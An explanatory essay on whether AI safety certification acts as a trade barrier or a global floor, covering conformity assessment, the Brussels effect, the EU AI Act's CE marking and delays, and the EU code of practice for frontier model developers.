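# Whether AI safety certification becomes a trade barrier or a global floor

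## What certification is and how it crosses borders

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that something meets stated requirements. Aircraft parts and many medical devices have long needed such statements before anyone could sell them. Governments and large buyers now ask for similar proof from companies that build or use artificial intelligence. They may want a certificate, an auditor's report, or only a declaration that the company signs itself.

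Countries require certification for safety, but the requirement also affects trade. If every country insists on its own proof, a developer has to pass much the same examination for each one, and some developers will give up. The requirement is then a trade barrier, meaning here that it keeps out or burdens foreign suppliers more than safety requires. If many countries accept one proof, or if developers follow the strictest rules wherever they sell, the requirement can become a global floor, a minimum of safety practice that developers meet in all their markets, including those that do not require it.

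Fragmentation is easier to see now than convergence. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites databases that list more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 international standards related to it. The paper describes firms that do not know which of these to follow, or whom to hire to check their compliance. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and Google would gain from simpler rules, but the counts do not depend on Google's interest.

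### From requirement to certificate

A law or a customer might require a tool that ranks job applicants to be accurate and not to discriminate. That requirement is too general to test, so a standards organisation writes a standard, a technical document that explains how to meet the requirement and, ideally, how to measure success. Someone then checks the tool, or the company behind it, against the standard. This step is called conformity assessment, and it covers testing, inspection and audit. An independent body that is satisfied with the result can issue a certificate.

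An accreditation body confirms that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent. In Europe, these bodies get their authority from governments. Separate organisations write the standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes many of the standards in question but does not certify anyone, as ISO's *Conformity assessment* makes clear.

ISO also classifies assessments by which of three parties performs them. A supplier can assess its own product and declare the result, which is quick and cheap, but the supplier has the most to gain from a good result. A customer has good reason to want an accurate result but may have little access to the supplier's files, and the next customer will have to repeat the work. An independent body can produce one finding that serves many buyers, and only this third kind of assessment counts as certification.

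A certificate can cover quite different things, and people outside the field often run them together.

A management-system certificate covers an organisation. The main one for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, and the auditor checks whether the company has working procedures for developing or using AI as it intends. A product certificate covers a particular system, including its data, model, software and hardware, and involves some monitoring after certification. A test of a model's behaviour is narrower than either. A laboratory runs the model on set tasks and reports the results, which become evidence for a certificate only once somebody has decided what score is good enough.

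Kuch and Kirmes, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, argue in *AI Certification* that the procedures for certifying AI already exist but the measurements do not. In 2024 there was no agreed measure of bias in a dataset, no threshold above which a model counts as robust, and no standard test that two laboratories could run and expect matching results. Developers test their own models all the time, but a method that works inside one company may not give comparable results elsewhere. Kuch and Kirmes conclude that management-system certificates are "the only trust anchor available" for large neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

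The certificate that is easiest to standardise across countries gives the least information about what a model will do. We should expect some enthusiasm for this system from accreditors, since they make their living from it.

### Three routes across a border

A certificate from one country has no automatic force in another. An importing state can give it force by keeping its own rules but accepting foreign test results. A laboratory in the exporting country tests the product against the importing country's requirements, and the regulator there accepts the report as if it came from a domestic laboratory. States usually arrange this through a mutual recognition agreement. The rules still differ between countries, so the product may need several tests, but the company can have them all done at home. Firms in Chinese Taipei said the main benefit of local assessment was saving time, ahead of easier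 communication with the laboratory and lower cost, according to a survey in the WTO's *Thematic Sessions on Conformity Assessment Procedures* (2016).

A state can also accept foreign rules as equivalent to its own, so that one test against one set of requirements is enough for both markets. This saves the company more, but the state has to trust the foreign legislature as well as the foreign laboratory. A state can accept foreign rules even if the other side does not reciprocate. For example, a country that trades heavily with the EU has some reason to admit any product bearing the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, without further approval.

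The remaining route needs no government, only buyers who ask for the certificate. Kuch and Kirmes mention that a management-system certificate is useful in tenders and contracts between businesses even though no law requires one. This demand can cross borders without any agreement between governments. But it affects only suppliers whose customers care about certification, and a customer can drop the requirement from the next contract.

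Trade officials have long wanted governments to recognize more of one another's assessments. *Recognition of Conformity Assessment Procedures and Results* (2021), a recommendation from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), urges governments to develop agreements for accepting one another's results and to avoid duplicate assessments that safety and public health do not justify. The exception for safety is important for AI because governments disagree about what safety requires.

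The binding rules are in the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accept. The WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* says the agreement aims to ensure that product rules, standards and assessments do not discriminate and "do not create unnecessary obstacles to trade". Members keep the right to protect health, safety and the environment, and the agreement strongly encourages them to build on international standards. Much therefore depends on whether an obstacle is "unnecessary". *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a summary by the Office of the US Trade Representative, notes that the agreement applies to industrial and agricultural products and that separate agreements cover the specifications governments set for their own purchases. The TBT Agreement therefore largely does not apply when a ministry requires a certificate in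 its tenders.

### The Brussels effect

Recognition explains how one country comes to accept another's proof of compliance, but not why a company would follow a foreign rule in a market where nobody demands it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU exports its rules without treaties or asking other states to cooperate. Companies want access to its market, and many then find it simpler to follow one set of rules everywhere.

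Five conditions have to hold together, and Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, sets them out:

1. The jurisdiction has a consumer market so large that companies cannot afford to skip it.
2. It has regulatory capacity, meaning institutions able to write detailed rules and enforce them.
3. It has the political will to make those rules strict.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they live, whereas capital can leave for a friendlier jurisdiction.
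5. Companies find it impossible or unprofitable to divide their production between strict and lax markets. Bradford's term is non-divisibility.

The theory depends mainly on non-divisibility, which has several sources. A global merger cannot go ahead in one country only, so the strictest competition authority decides for all of them. An online service's privacy settings may be built so deeply into its design that they are hard to separate by region. Economies of scale can make two versions wasteful even where they are feasible. Some firms also do not want to tell customers in one country that they get less protection than Europeans.

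Where the conditions hold, Bradford thinks the stricter regulator is bound to prevail. Strictness alone does not seem to explain this, though. In the same interview, Bradford says technology companies have not applied China's stricter rules on online speech outside China because customers elsewhere reject the values behind them.

The Brussels effect is de facto when EU rules spread through companies' own choices, and de jure when other governments write similar rules into their law. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* firmly distinguishes both from the direct reach of EU law over foreign companies whose actions have effects inside the EU. A Californian developer that meets EU rules for its European customers is obeying EU law, which is not yet a Brussels effect.

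Companies' adoption of an EU rule can in principle lead other governments to adopt it, because a company that already follows the rule everywhere has a reason to lobby its own government to impose it on local competitors. There is little evidence of this happening. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) found it demonstrated for only one EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management. Governments more often copy EU rules because they think the text is good or because they want to stay on good terms with a large market. Critics dislike the second motive. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, objects that people in the copying countries live under rules that they had no part in making and that ignore local conditions.

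The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, is the usual example of success, but even its success was only partial. A 2019 thesis that Siegmann and Anderljung cite found that 58% of popular websites voluntarily offered American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere.

### One version or two

Whether a company extends a strict rule to a lax market is a matter of comparing costs. Let $V$ be what strict practice costs the company in the lax market, including any sales it loses because buyers there like the strict version less. Let $D$ be the cost of keeping a separate version for that market. The company applies the strict rule everywhere when

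$$D > V.$$

It has another option, which is to abandon the strict market. If $P$ is its profit there before compliance and $C$ the cost of complying there, it leaves when $C > P$. Strictly speaking the two decisions interact, because a company that leaves needs neither a second version nor strict practice elsewhere. The full condition for leaving is

$$C + \min(D, V) > P.$$

In an invented example, a company sells its applicant-ranking tool in a strict market and a lax one. Over the product's life, it expects a profit of €20 million in the strict market before compliance costs. The law there requires more representative training data and regular checks of the rankings, which cost €8 million. Running the same checks in the lax market would cost €3 million and lose €1 million in sales, so $V$ is €4 million. Maintaining a second model with its own data would cost €9 million. The company sells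 the strict version in both markets because a second model would cost more than $V$, and it stays in the strict market because the total cost of €12 million is less than the €20 million profit.

If the lax market were three times as large, the second model would still cost €9 million, but strict practice there would cost €12 million, so the company would split its product. This is a problem for the idea of a floor that starts in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU at 15% or more of the world AI market, so the rest of the world could be more than five times as large, which would raise any cost that depends on the number of customers. If the lax market stayed at its original size but profit in the strict one fell to €10 million, the company could cover the €8 million but not the €12 million, and it would leave the strict market.

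$D$ depends on how early in development the two versions have to split. Siegmann and Anderljung call a split near the start "early forking". Rules about training data or robustness to unfamiliar inputs can require it, because the developer may have to train a second model and then maintain both. Few companies that have already paid for the compliant model would want to pay for a worse one as well.

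Software is easy to change for a single market, even late in development or after release. A chatbot can tell only users in Europe that it is a machine, which takes little more than a check of the user's IP address. After a rule change in Europe in 2018, Tesla used a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do there and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A developer can withhold a feature, or access to a whole product, in much the same way.

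A rule that is easy to confine to one market may spread anyway, because $V$ can be close to zero too. Paperwork is the clearest case, since a developer that has documented a system's purpose, accuracy and likely failures for European customers can give the same document to everyone at almost no cost. Siegmann and Anderljung expect documentation to spread for that reason. They expect something similar of risk management, where much of the cost is in setup. A study for the European Commission estimated the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. Human oversight is less likely to spread, because it needs more staff as use grows.

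The forecast for training rules could be wrong if developers can satisfy such a rule late, by adjusting a finished model or filtering its output, because $D$ would then fall sharply. It could also be wrong if the rule itself requires local data. The 2021 draft of the AI Act that Siegmann and Anderljung analysed required datasets that reflect the place where a high-risk system will operate, high-risk being the Act's term for uses, such as hiring, that face its strictest product requirements. On a strict reading, a company would need a different model for each region, so the rule itself would divide the market. Siegmann and Anderljung also assume that a product that satisfies the EU satisfies everyone else, which is false if two governments make incompatible demands. And the draft they analysed had no duties for general-purpose models, which other companies use to build their products.

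### Paying for the same proof again

Companies pay to meet a requirement and pay again to prove they have met it. A company can behave identically in every market and still have to pay for an assessment in each. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an assessment costs €250,000, that four markets each require one, and that a small firm and a large firm both earn a 20% margin on sales.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
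|---|---|---|
| Sales in each market | €1 million | €500 million |
| Profit in each market before the fee | €0.2 million | €100 million |
| Total profit if it pays four fees | −€0.2 million | €399 million |
| Total profit if it pays one fee | €0.55 million | €399.75 million |

The small firm would lose money in every market if each charged a separate fee, so it would enter none, but with a single fee it enters all four. The three extra fees cost the large firm less than 0.2% of its profit, and it may be glad to pay them if they keep smaller rivals away. The barrier arises because governments refuse each other's paperwork, even though none of them has discriminated against anyone or set a safety requirement that is too high.

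The table leaves out a risk of accepting one assessment everywhere. If the assessor makes a careless mistake, four markets rely on it.

### Four questions

Whether a certificate is a trade barrier or a global floor therefore depends on several factors that can vary independently. Four questions apply to every case, from the CE mark to liability law.

Another country may accept the test results but not the rules behind them, or its private buyers may accept the proof while its regulators do not.

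Only a company's conduct in markets where it could lawfully do less shows whether it applies the rule voluntarily. Sales of a compliant product inside the EU don't show this, because the rule is mandatory there.

A rule can spread to many countries without changing safety practice much. More than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, but Siegmann and Anderljung note that it led to little litigation in the EU itself, and they doubt that it gave firms a strong reason to behave differently. Certification can also spread without changing much if it covers procedures that companies already had.

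When an AI system causes harm, the loss may fall on the developer, the business that deployed the system, the certifier, an insurer or the injured person. A certificate does not settle which of them bears it. Under EU law, a manufacturer that has met every product safety standard can still be liable for a defect.

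## The EU's CE marking for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and many people expected it to repeat the GDPR's success abroad. It regulates software with a method Europe has long used for toys, lifts and medical devices. A maker shows that its product meets the legal requirements, puts the CE mark on it, and can then sell it in every member state. Only high-risk systems need the mark. The Act bans a few uses of AI and puts far lighter duties, or none, on most of the rest.

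### A hiring tool from Toronto

Suppose a company in Toronto makes a tool that ranks job applicants and wants to sell it to employers in Germany and Spain. The company is the tool's provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and markets it under their own name. The Act would apply even if the company kept its servers in Canada. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act also covers foreign providers when only the system's output is used in the EU, and a ranked list of applicants is output.

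The company first has to work out whether its tool is high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU law already requires an outside assessor to check. Others are high-risk because of their use, and Annex III of the Act lists those uses, including education, credit scoring and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

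Article 6(3) exempts systems on that list that do not materially influence a decision. A program that only copied dates of employment from CVs into a table might qualify. A ranking tool would be unlikely to, since employers buy it to help them decide whom to interview. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Parliament and the member states kept a simpler version.

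Articles 9 to 15 then set out the requirements. The company must identify how the ranking could harm applicants and reduce those risks. It must check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, design the tool to keep logs, and give employers instructions they can follow. A person must be able to oversee the tool in use. The tool must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Article 17 adds a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and monitoring after sale. None of these articles sets a figure, such as the largest acceptable gap between the rankings of men and women.

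Under Article 43, the company itself checks whether its hiring tool complies. It follows a procedure called internal control, set out in Annex VI, in which it compares its quality management and technical documentation with the Act's requirements. If it finds that they comply, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark in digital form, and registers the tool in the EU database. Because the company is outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. If the tool is substantially modified, it must be assessed again.

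So the CE mark on a hiring tool will be the supplier's own statement, backed by the threat of fines, and not a certificate. This is quite generous for trade, because the Toronto company can do all the work in Toronto and a competitor in Turin has to do almost exactly the same work.

Self-assessment may help a company improve its system. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt a program that recognises emotions in faces, originally from an interactive art installation, and assessed it with a long questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The original data contained too little information about race and age to judge whether the program was fair, so they changed the data, retrained the model and assessed it again. The new version was more accurate and met the criteria for reliability and fairness, the only two of the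 questionnaire's six dimensions they examined.

That is decent evidence that self-assessment can improve a system when the people doing it want to find problems. But Autischer and colleagues had no customers waiting or sales to lose, and they chose which dimensions to examine. They also found that technical tests exposed faults that a review of the documents alone could miss, which is a little worrying for a procedure that relies so much on documents.

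### Who needs an outside assessor

| System | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
| Biometrics, where the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | Provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | Optional |
| Biometrics, in other cases | Annex VII | Yes |
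| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The procedure in the law for that product | Depends on the product law |

Annex III covers eight areas, but only biometrics can involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments under EU law. Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and later checks that the provider is maintaining the quality management system. The program that Autischer and colleagues assessed falls under biometrics, so its provider could not lawfully rely on self-assessment until the relevant standards exist.

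In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) reviewed the procedures in each of the product laws and found that AI in a product is high-risk only if the product law already requires an outside assessor. Otherwise, the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply, even when the AI performs a safety function. But legislators generally sorted these products by risk without AI in mind, and adding AI may be what makes a product dangerous. For example, most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, including some software that informs decisions on which a patient's life may depend. Jacobs and colleagues also found that several of the product procedures involve no audit of the maker's quality management, which is central to the Act's own two procedures.

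All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, which would have more to do if more systems needed outside assessment. Their reading of the law still seems sound, and the Act's own recitals state that product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI.

Unlike the maker of the hiring tool, a Toronto company that made a face-recognition system would probably need a notified body, and it could not simply use a Canadian one. Article 39 allows an assessor from outside the EU to do a notified body's work only if the EU has an agreement with the assessor's country. The European Commission's *Recital 127* page explains that recognizing foreign assessors is in line with the EU's commitments under the TBT Agreement, and that the Commission should "actively explore" ways to do so, in particular through mutual recognition agreements. The recital does not name any partner countries,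 and no agreement covering the AI Act appears to exist.

European assessors may be scarce too. A body must apply to a national authority, which verifies its competence and then notifies the Commission and the other member states, according to the *Notification* page of Germany's Bundesnetzagentur. There is no reliable count of how many bodies have completed this process for the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), which amended the Act in July 2026, attributes part of the Act's troubles to the late arrival of national assessment frameworks. It lets bodies apply once for designation under several laws. It also lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

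That temporary permission expires in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products start to apply. Makers who prepare early can use it, but those who wait will depend on fully designated bodies. With some exceptions, the Commission itself will be the assessor when a company has built a system on its own general-purpose model and that system needs outside assessment.

### The missing standards

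Under Article 40, a provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity: authorities have to assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The presumption applies only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one has to show for itself that it meets the requirements.

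The Commission tasked two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, with writing these standards. The first they finished for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it "a fundamental step towards regulatory compliance". According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the two organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision.

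No other standard for the Act seems to have got that far. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported that in July the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public consultation. The drafts on bias and data quality, which matter most for a hiring tool, had gone to the Commission, with consultation due to start in September.

The Toronto company can therefore follow a European standard for how it runs its organisation, but not yet for how its tool treats applicants. German accreditors described the same gap in 2024.

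For biometrics, the lack of standards also worsens the lack of assessors, because every provider needs a notified body until the standards or common specifications are complete.

Foreign companies also have reason to care who writes the standards. European and international bodies normally develop AI standards in parallel, so that one text can serve both. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, already existed when the Act became law. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that, according to a May 2024 statement by the EU's AI Office, the standard did not fully match the Act, so Europe wrote its own. Then the Commission pressed CEN and CENELEC to finish sooner, and they changed their procedure so that a smaller group could complete the drafts. The main international committee on AI standards responded by pausing the parallel work.

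Peter Brown, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, argues that the Commission made a serious mistake by paying for new European standards before looking for existing international ones that satisfied the law. He also says that standards written without open consensus could conflict with WTO guidelines on technical barriers to trade. Europe's national standards bodies vote in both the European and the international committees, while bodies from elsewhere have no vote on European standards that their industries may need to follow. Britain is in an awkward position because it remains a member of the European standards system but also wants to keep its standing in the international one.

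Supporters of the change replied that the standards have to match the Act's legal obligations. They have a point, since ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose its own aims, which the Act does not. But that is a reason for the content to differ, not for fewer people to write it. Foreign suppliers face a real but modest burden. A Toronto company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could probably reuse many of its procedures in Europe, but the certificate would give it no presumption of conformity.

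### The Omnibus and its new dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, with the standards still unfinished, the Commission proposed a delay. The resulting Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

The rules for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Omnibus attributes the postponement to late standards, specifications and guidance, and to delays in setting up national authorities. According to its recitals, keeping the original date without these in place would have raised compliance costs by more than was justified. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a further change meant to reduce duplication. The Commission must now request standards that satisfy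 both the AI Act and the product laws, so that a medical device maker, for example, could work from one set.

AI in machines no longer goes through the ordinary procedure and will instead come under the separate law on machinery. By August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to that law that give similar protection.

Fixed dates give companies more certainty than a promise to begin whenever the standards are ready. But if the drafts on bias and data quality are delayed, the EU may again reach a deadline, in late 2027, without finished standards.

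An exemption for systems already on the market softens the deadline more than the delay does. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system in the EU before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. The Toronto company could launch its tool in November 2027 and sell that version for years with no CE mark. Developers update AI products often, so the exemption may not last long in practice, but it rewards companies for rushing a product out and then leaving it unchanged.

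As of December 2026, the Act does not yet require any hiring tool to carry the CE mark. Other parts of the Act already apply, including its bans, its transparency rules for chatbots and its obligations for companies that develop general-purpose models. The only worldwide effects of the high-risk rules visible so far are the steps that companies and governments are taking before those rules apply.

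### About a hundred companies

The best-known evidence that companies are doing so comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Its 2026 report with UNESCO, *Responsible AI in practice*, examined what 2,972 companies around the world had published about their use of AI. Of these, 13% said they aligned their strategy with a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of that group cited the AI Act. A later analysis by the foundation, using 2,973 companies, found that 47% of the companies citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU. Hajdari's Euronews article, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reported the result as a sign that the Act was shaping practice well beyond Europe.

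The percentages sound large until one multiplies them:

$$2{,}973 \times 0.13 \times 0.53 \times 0.47 \approx 96$$

About 96 companies outside the EU, or around 3% of the sample, cite the Act (the range is 91 to 102, allowing for rounding). About 34 of them (35%) are American, and roughly half of those are in information technology. The foundation is more cautious than the headline. Hajdari quotes its judgement that the effect is "not yet broad-based", though visible and concentrated where companies have the strongest commercial reasons to align.

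Some of the press coverage overstates the data. Hajdari writes that nearly half the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but the figure is based on where companies are headquartered. An American company that sells high-risk AI in Europe will still have to comply, as the article later explains. Hajdari also writes that 13% of companies have any formal framework for governing AI, whereas the original report says that 13% publicly align their strategy with one, so a company with strict internal rules could fall outside that 13%. The article also says that the rules for hiring, credit and healthcare become binding in August 2026, but the Omnibus has replaced that date.

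A mention of the Act in an annual report is also weak evidence of what a company does. In the same dataset, 40% of all the companies reported that a board or committee oversees AI, but only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems, and 72% reported no impact assessment of any kind. Putting AI on a committee's agenda is easier than changing how a system works. Companies outside the EU that cite the Act do better than EU companies on having an AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data. The Act may influence them, or it may only be that companies with large compliance departments both cite foreign laws and publish a lot about themselves. Counting mentions could also understate the Act's influence, since some companies may follow its requirements without saying so.

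None of these figures shows what companies do in markets where they could lawfully do less. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article that welcomes the foundation's findings, argues that many global companies will find it too complex and risky to govern AI differently in each market. It also notes that after the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, some American companies changed only the services they offered in Europe. Companies could likewise change a hiring tool only for the European market.

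### Few copies

Governments have been slower than companies to take an interest. In an analysis for CEPA, a Washington think tank focused on transatlantic relations, Anda Bologa found very few countries following the Act. The analysis is undated but appears to be from 2025, so the status of some bills it describes may have changed.

Peru had gone furthest, with two AI laws that echo the Act and another seventeen bills, although analysts doubted it had the means to enforce them. Brazil's Senate had approved a bill that sorts AI systems by risk, but the lower house had yet to vote on it. Industry had already got some of the bill's high-risk provisions weakened. Canada had been working on a bill with similar aims since 2022, but it lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Greenleaf adds Chile to the countries whose legislators have drawn on the Act.

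South Korea passed a law in December 2024 that adopts only part of the European model. Its AI Basic Act uses the same language of risk and transparency. Developers of "high-impact" systems must file a risk review with a ministry and may seek outside certification, but they don't need to prepare an extensive technical file before a product goes on sale. The largest fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), while EU fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

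Most of the systems in Annex III, including hiring tools, need no outside audit in Europe, so CEPA's statement that start-ups must pay auditors before they launch is wrong for those systems. Korea has no compulsory outside audits either, which makes this a smaller difference between Korea and Europe than the major one CEPA describes. The differences that would matter to a developer are the documentation it must prepare before selling and the size of the fine.

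Elsewhere, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand had chosen lighter rules. Switzerland had decided against copying the Act, though its officials wanted Swiss rules to be compatible enough that domestic companies would not suffer. Norway was adopting the Act in full, but it belongs to the EU's single market and routinely adopts EU market rules, so this is weak evidence of the Act's appeal.

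CEPA reports several explanations for the lack of imitators. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo thinks the Act is too complicated to copy, because it combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a single law. The EU also acted before international discussions of AI had settled, and many governments see more benefit than danger in the technology. Cost probably matters as well, because a government that copies the Act has to set up authorities and find standards, which Europe itself has struggled to do.

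### What the theories predicted

Anu Bradford wrote in *Digital Empires* (2023) that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". She wrote this before the EU had agreed the final text of the AI Act, and Crum (2025) points out in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that her book does not mention ChatGPT or any other large language model. AI only partly meets her conditions for such an effect, because developers can often release a separate version of a product in Europe. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) also finds the effect less apparent than when the EU was regulating online shops and social media.

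Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expected the AI Act to spread and thought this would do some harm. They objected to its basis in product safety law, which treats risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its severity. This works for a lift that might fall but less well for fundamental rights, because some violations are hard to quantify and others build up from many small harms. For example, a hiring tool might slightly lower older applicants' chances at each employer that uses it. No single rejection would look serious, but an applicant who met the same tool at fifty employers could be out of work for a long time.

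Almada and Radu also object that the Act leaves providers to translate abstract legal requirements into software, with help from standards that private bodies write in technical language and largely out of public view. Countries that copied this approach would get rules that look like European law but give less protection than the EU says it wants, and a better treaty would become harder to agree. They already saw this happening in the Council of Europe, a separate organisation with more members than the EU, where the EU was pressing for an AI convention along the lines of the Act.

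The hiring tool example supports the critics of the Act's design, because the company that profits from the tool decides what counts as fair and, for now, has no standard to follow. Their fear that this model would spread worldwide looks less justified, because few countries have copied it.

Crum's own theory, experimentalist governance, is that when nobody is sure how to regulate a new technology, governments try different things, watch the results and borrow what seems to work. In this account, the EU is one experimenter among several, and other countries influence it in turn. He thinks the theory fits AI better than it fit data protection, because AI's risks are less certain and its market may be less concentrated in a few companies. Companies may also want some regulation, because they cannot win public trust in their products by themselves. He finds the Act itself largely procedural,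 with much left to decide later.

South Korea's selective borrowing fits Crum's theory well, but the Omnibus fits it only in part. The EU did revise its rules in response to experience, but that experience was its own failure to get standards and authorities ready, and its official reasons do not mention lessons from abroad. Experimentalism may also be so flexible that it can explain almost any pattern short of complete imitation. Bradford's theory at least makes a prediction that could fail. After 2 December 2027, companies like the one in Toronto will have to produce the documentation and bias checks for their European customers, and observers can then check whether their Canadian customers get them as well.

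## The EU code of practice for frontier developers

The company in Toronto may not have trained the model inside its hiring tool. Many such products run on another company's general-purpose model, and the AI Act has separate rules for that model's developer. Those rules have applied since August 2025, so there is some evidence of their effects. They don't require a CE mark or a certificate. A developer can instead follow a voluntary code of practice and report to the European Commission on how it does so.

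### Models above the threshold

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as risk that is specific to the most capable models and could do widespread damage in the EU, for example to public health or security. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other attacks.

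Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, or FLOP. A FLOP is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and the threshold counts every step in the training. By a common rule of thumb, a language model needs about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would therefore need

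$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP},$$

which is just above the threshold.

This count is fairly easy to check, but it does not measure how dangerous a model is. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The Commission can add such a model to the group, and a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not belong in the group.

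### What signatories promise

The code appeared on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk and contains ten commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance and gives signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so it offers weaker assurance than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

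A signatory starts by writing a framework, a document that explains how it will find, measure and reduce the most serious risks. It always has to consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each of these, the signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describes the protections each tier would require. A tier for cyberattacks might begin where a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The signatory also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. It gives an unredacted copy of the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and reviews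 the framework at least once a year.

The signatory then tests the model. A model that fails a dangerous task may succeed with better instructions or tools, so the testers have to match the skill of the people likely to misuse it. They should have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, and the code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. The signatory may continue with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. It sets its own standard for what is acceptable, but has to justify it.

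The justification goes into a model report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model reaches the market. The report covers the evaluation results, how the signatory decided to proceed, and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. It also contains at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can form their own view. A signatory acting in good faith can send an interim report and take up to 15 more working days to deliver the full one. Signatories publish summaries of the report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

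The code also covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. A signatory can satisfy this part by having a board committee oversee the risks, making the executives who run research and products responsible for managing those risks, and giving a different executive the job of monitoring. An internal audit function checks the arrangement. In October 2026 the European Commission published a legal analysis of this part, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which includes a checklist.

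A signatory has two days to report that its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

### When a developer can do without outside evaluators

A signatory must test the model itself and also have qualified outsiders evaluate it. The outsiders need expertise in the risk and in testing, and they must be able to keep information secure. They must also be independent, meaning they don't depend on the developer for money or management and can reach their own conclusions. A testing firm that earned most of its income from one developer would presumably not count as independent.

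This arrangement is better for trade than the one for face recognition. The evaluator does not have to be a notified body, so an American developer can use an American or British evaluator without waiting for a mutual recognition agreement. But nobody accredits the evaluators. The developer chooses them and explains to the AI Office why they are qualified.

There are two exemptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and the developer has to establish this separately for each risk. The reference model must have been through the full process already, with its report at the AI Office, or have been on sale before the code appeared. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. It then has to meet three conditions:

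1. It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

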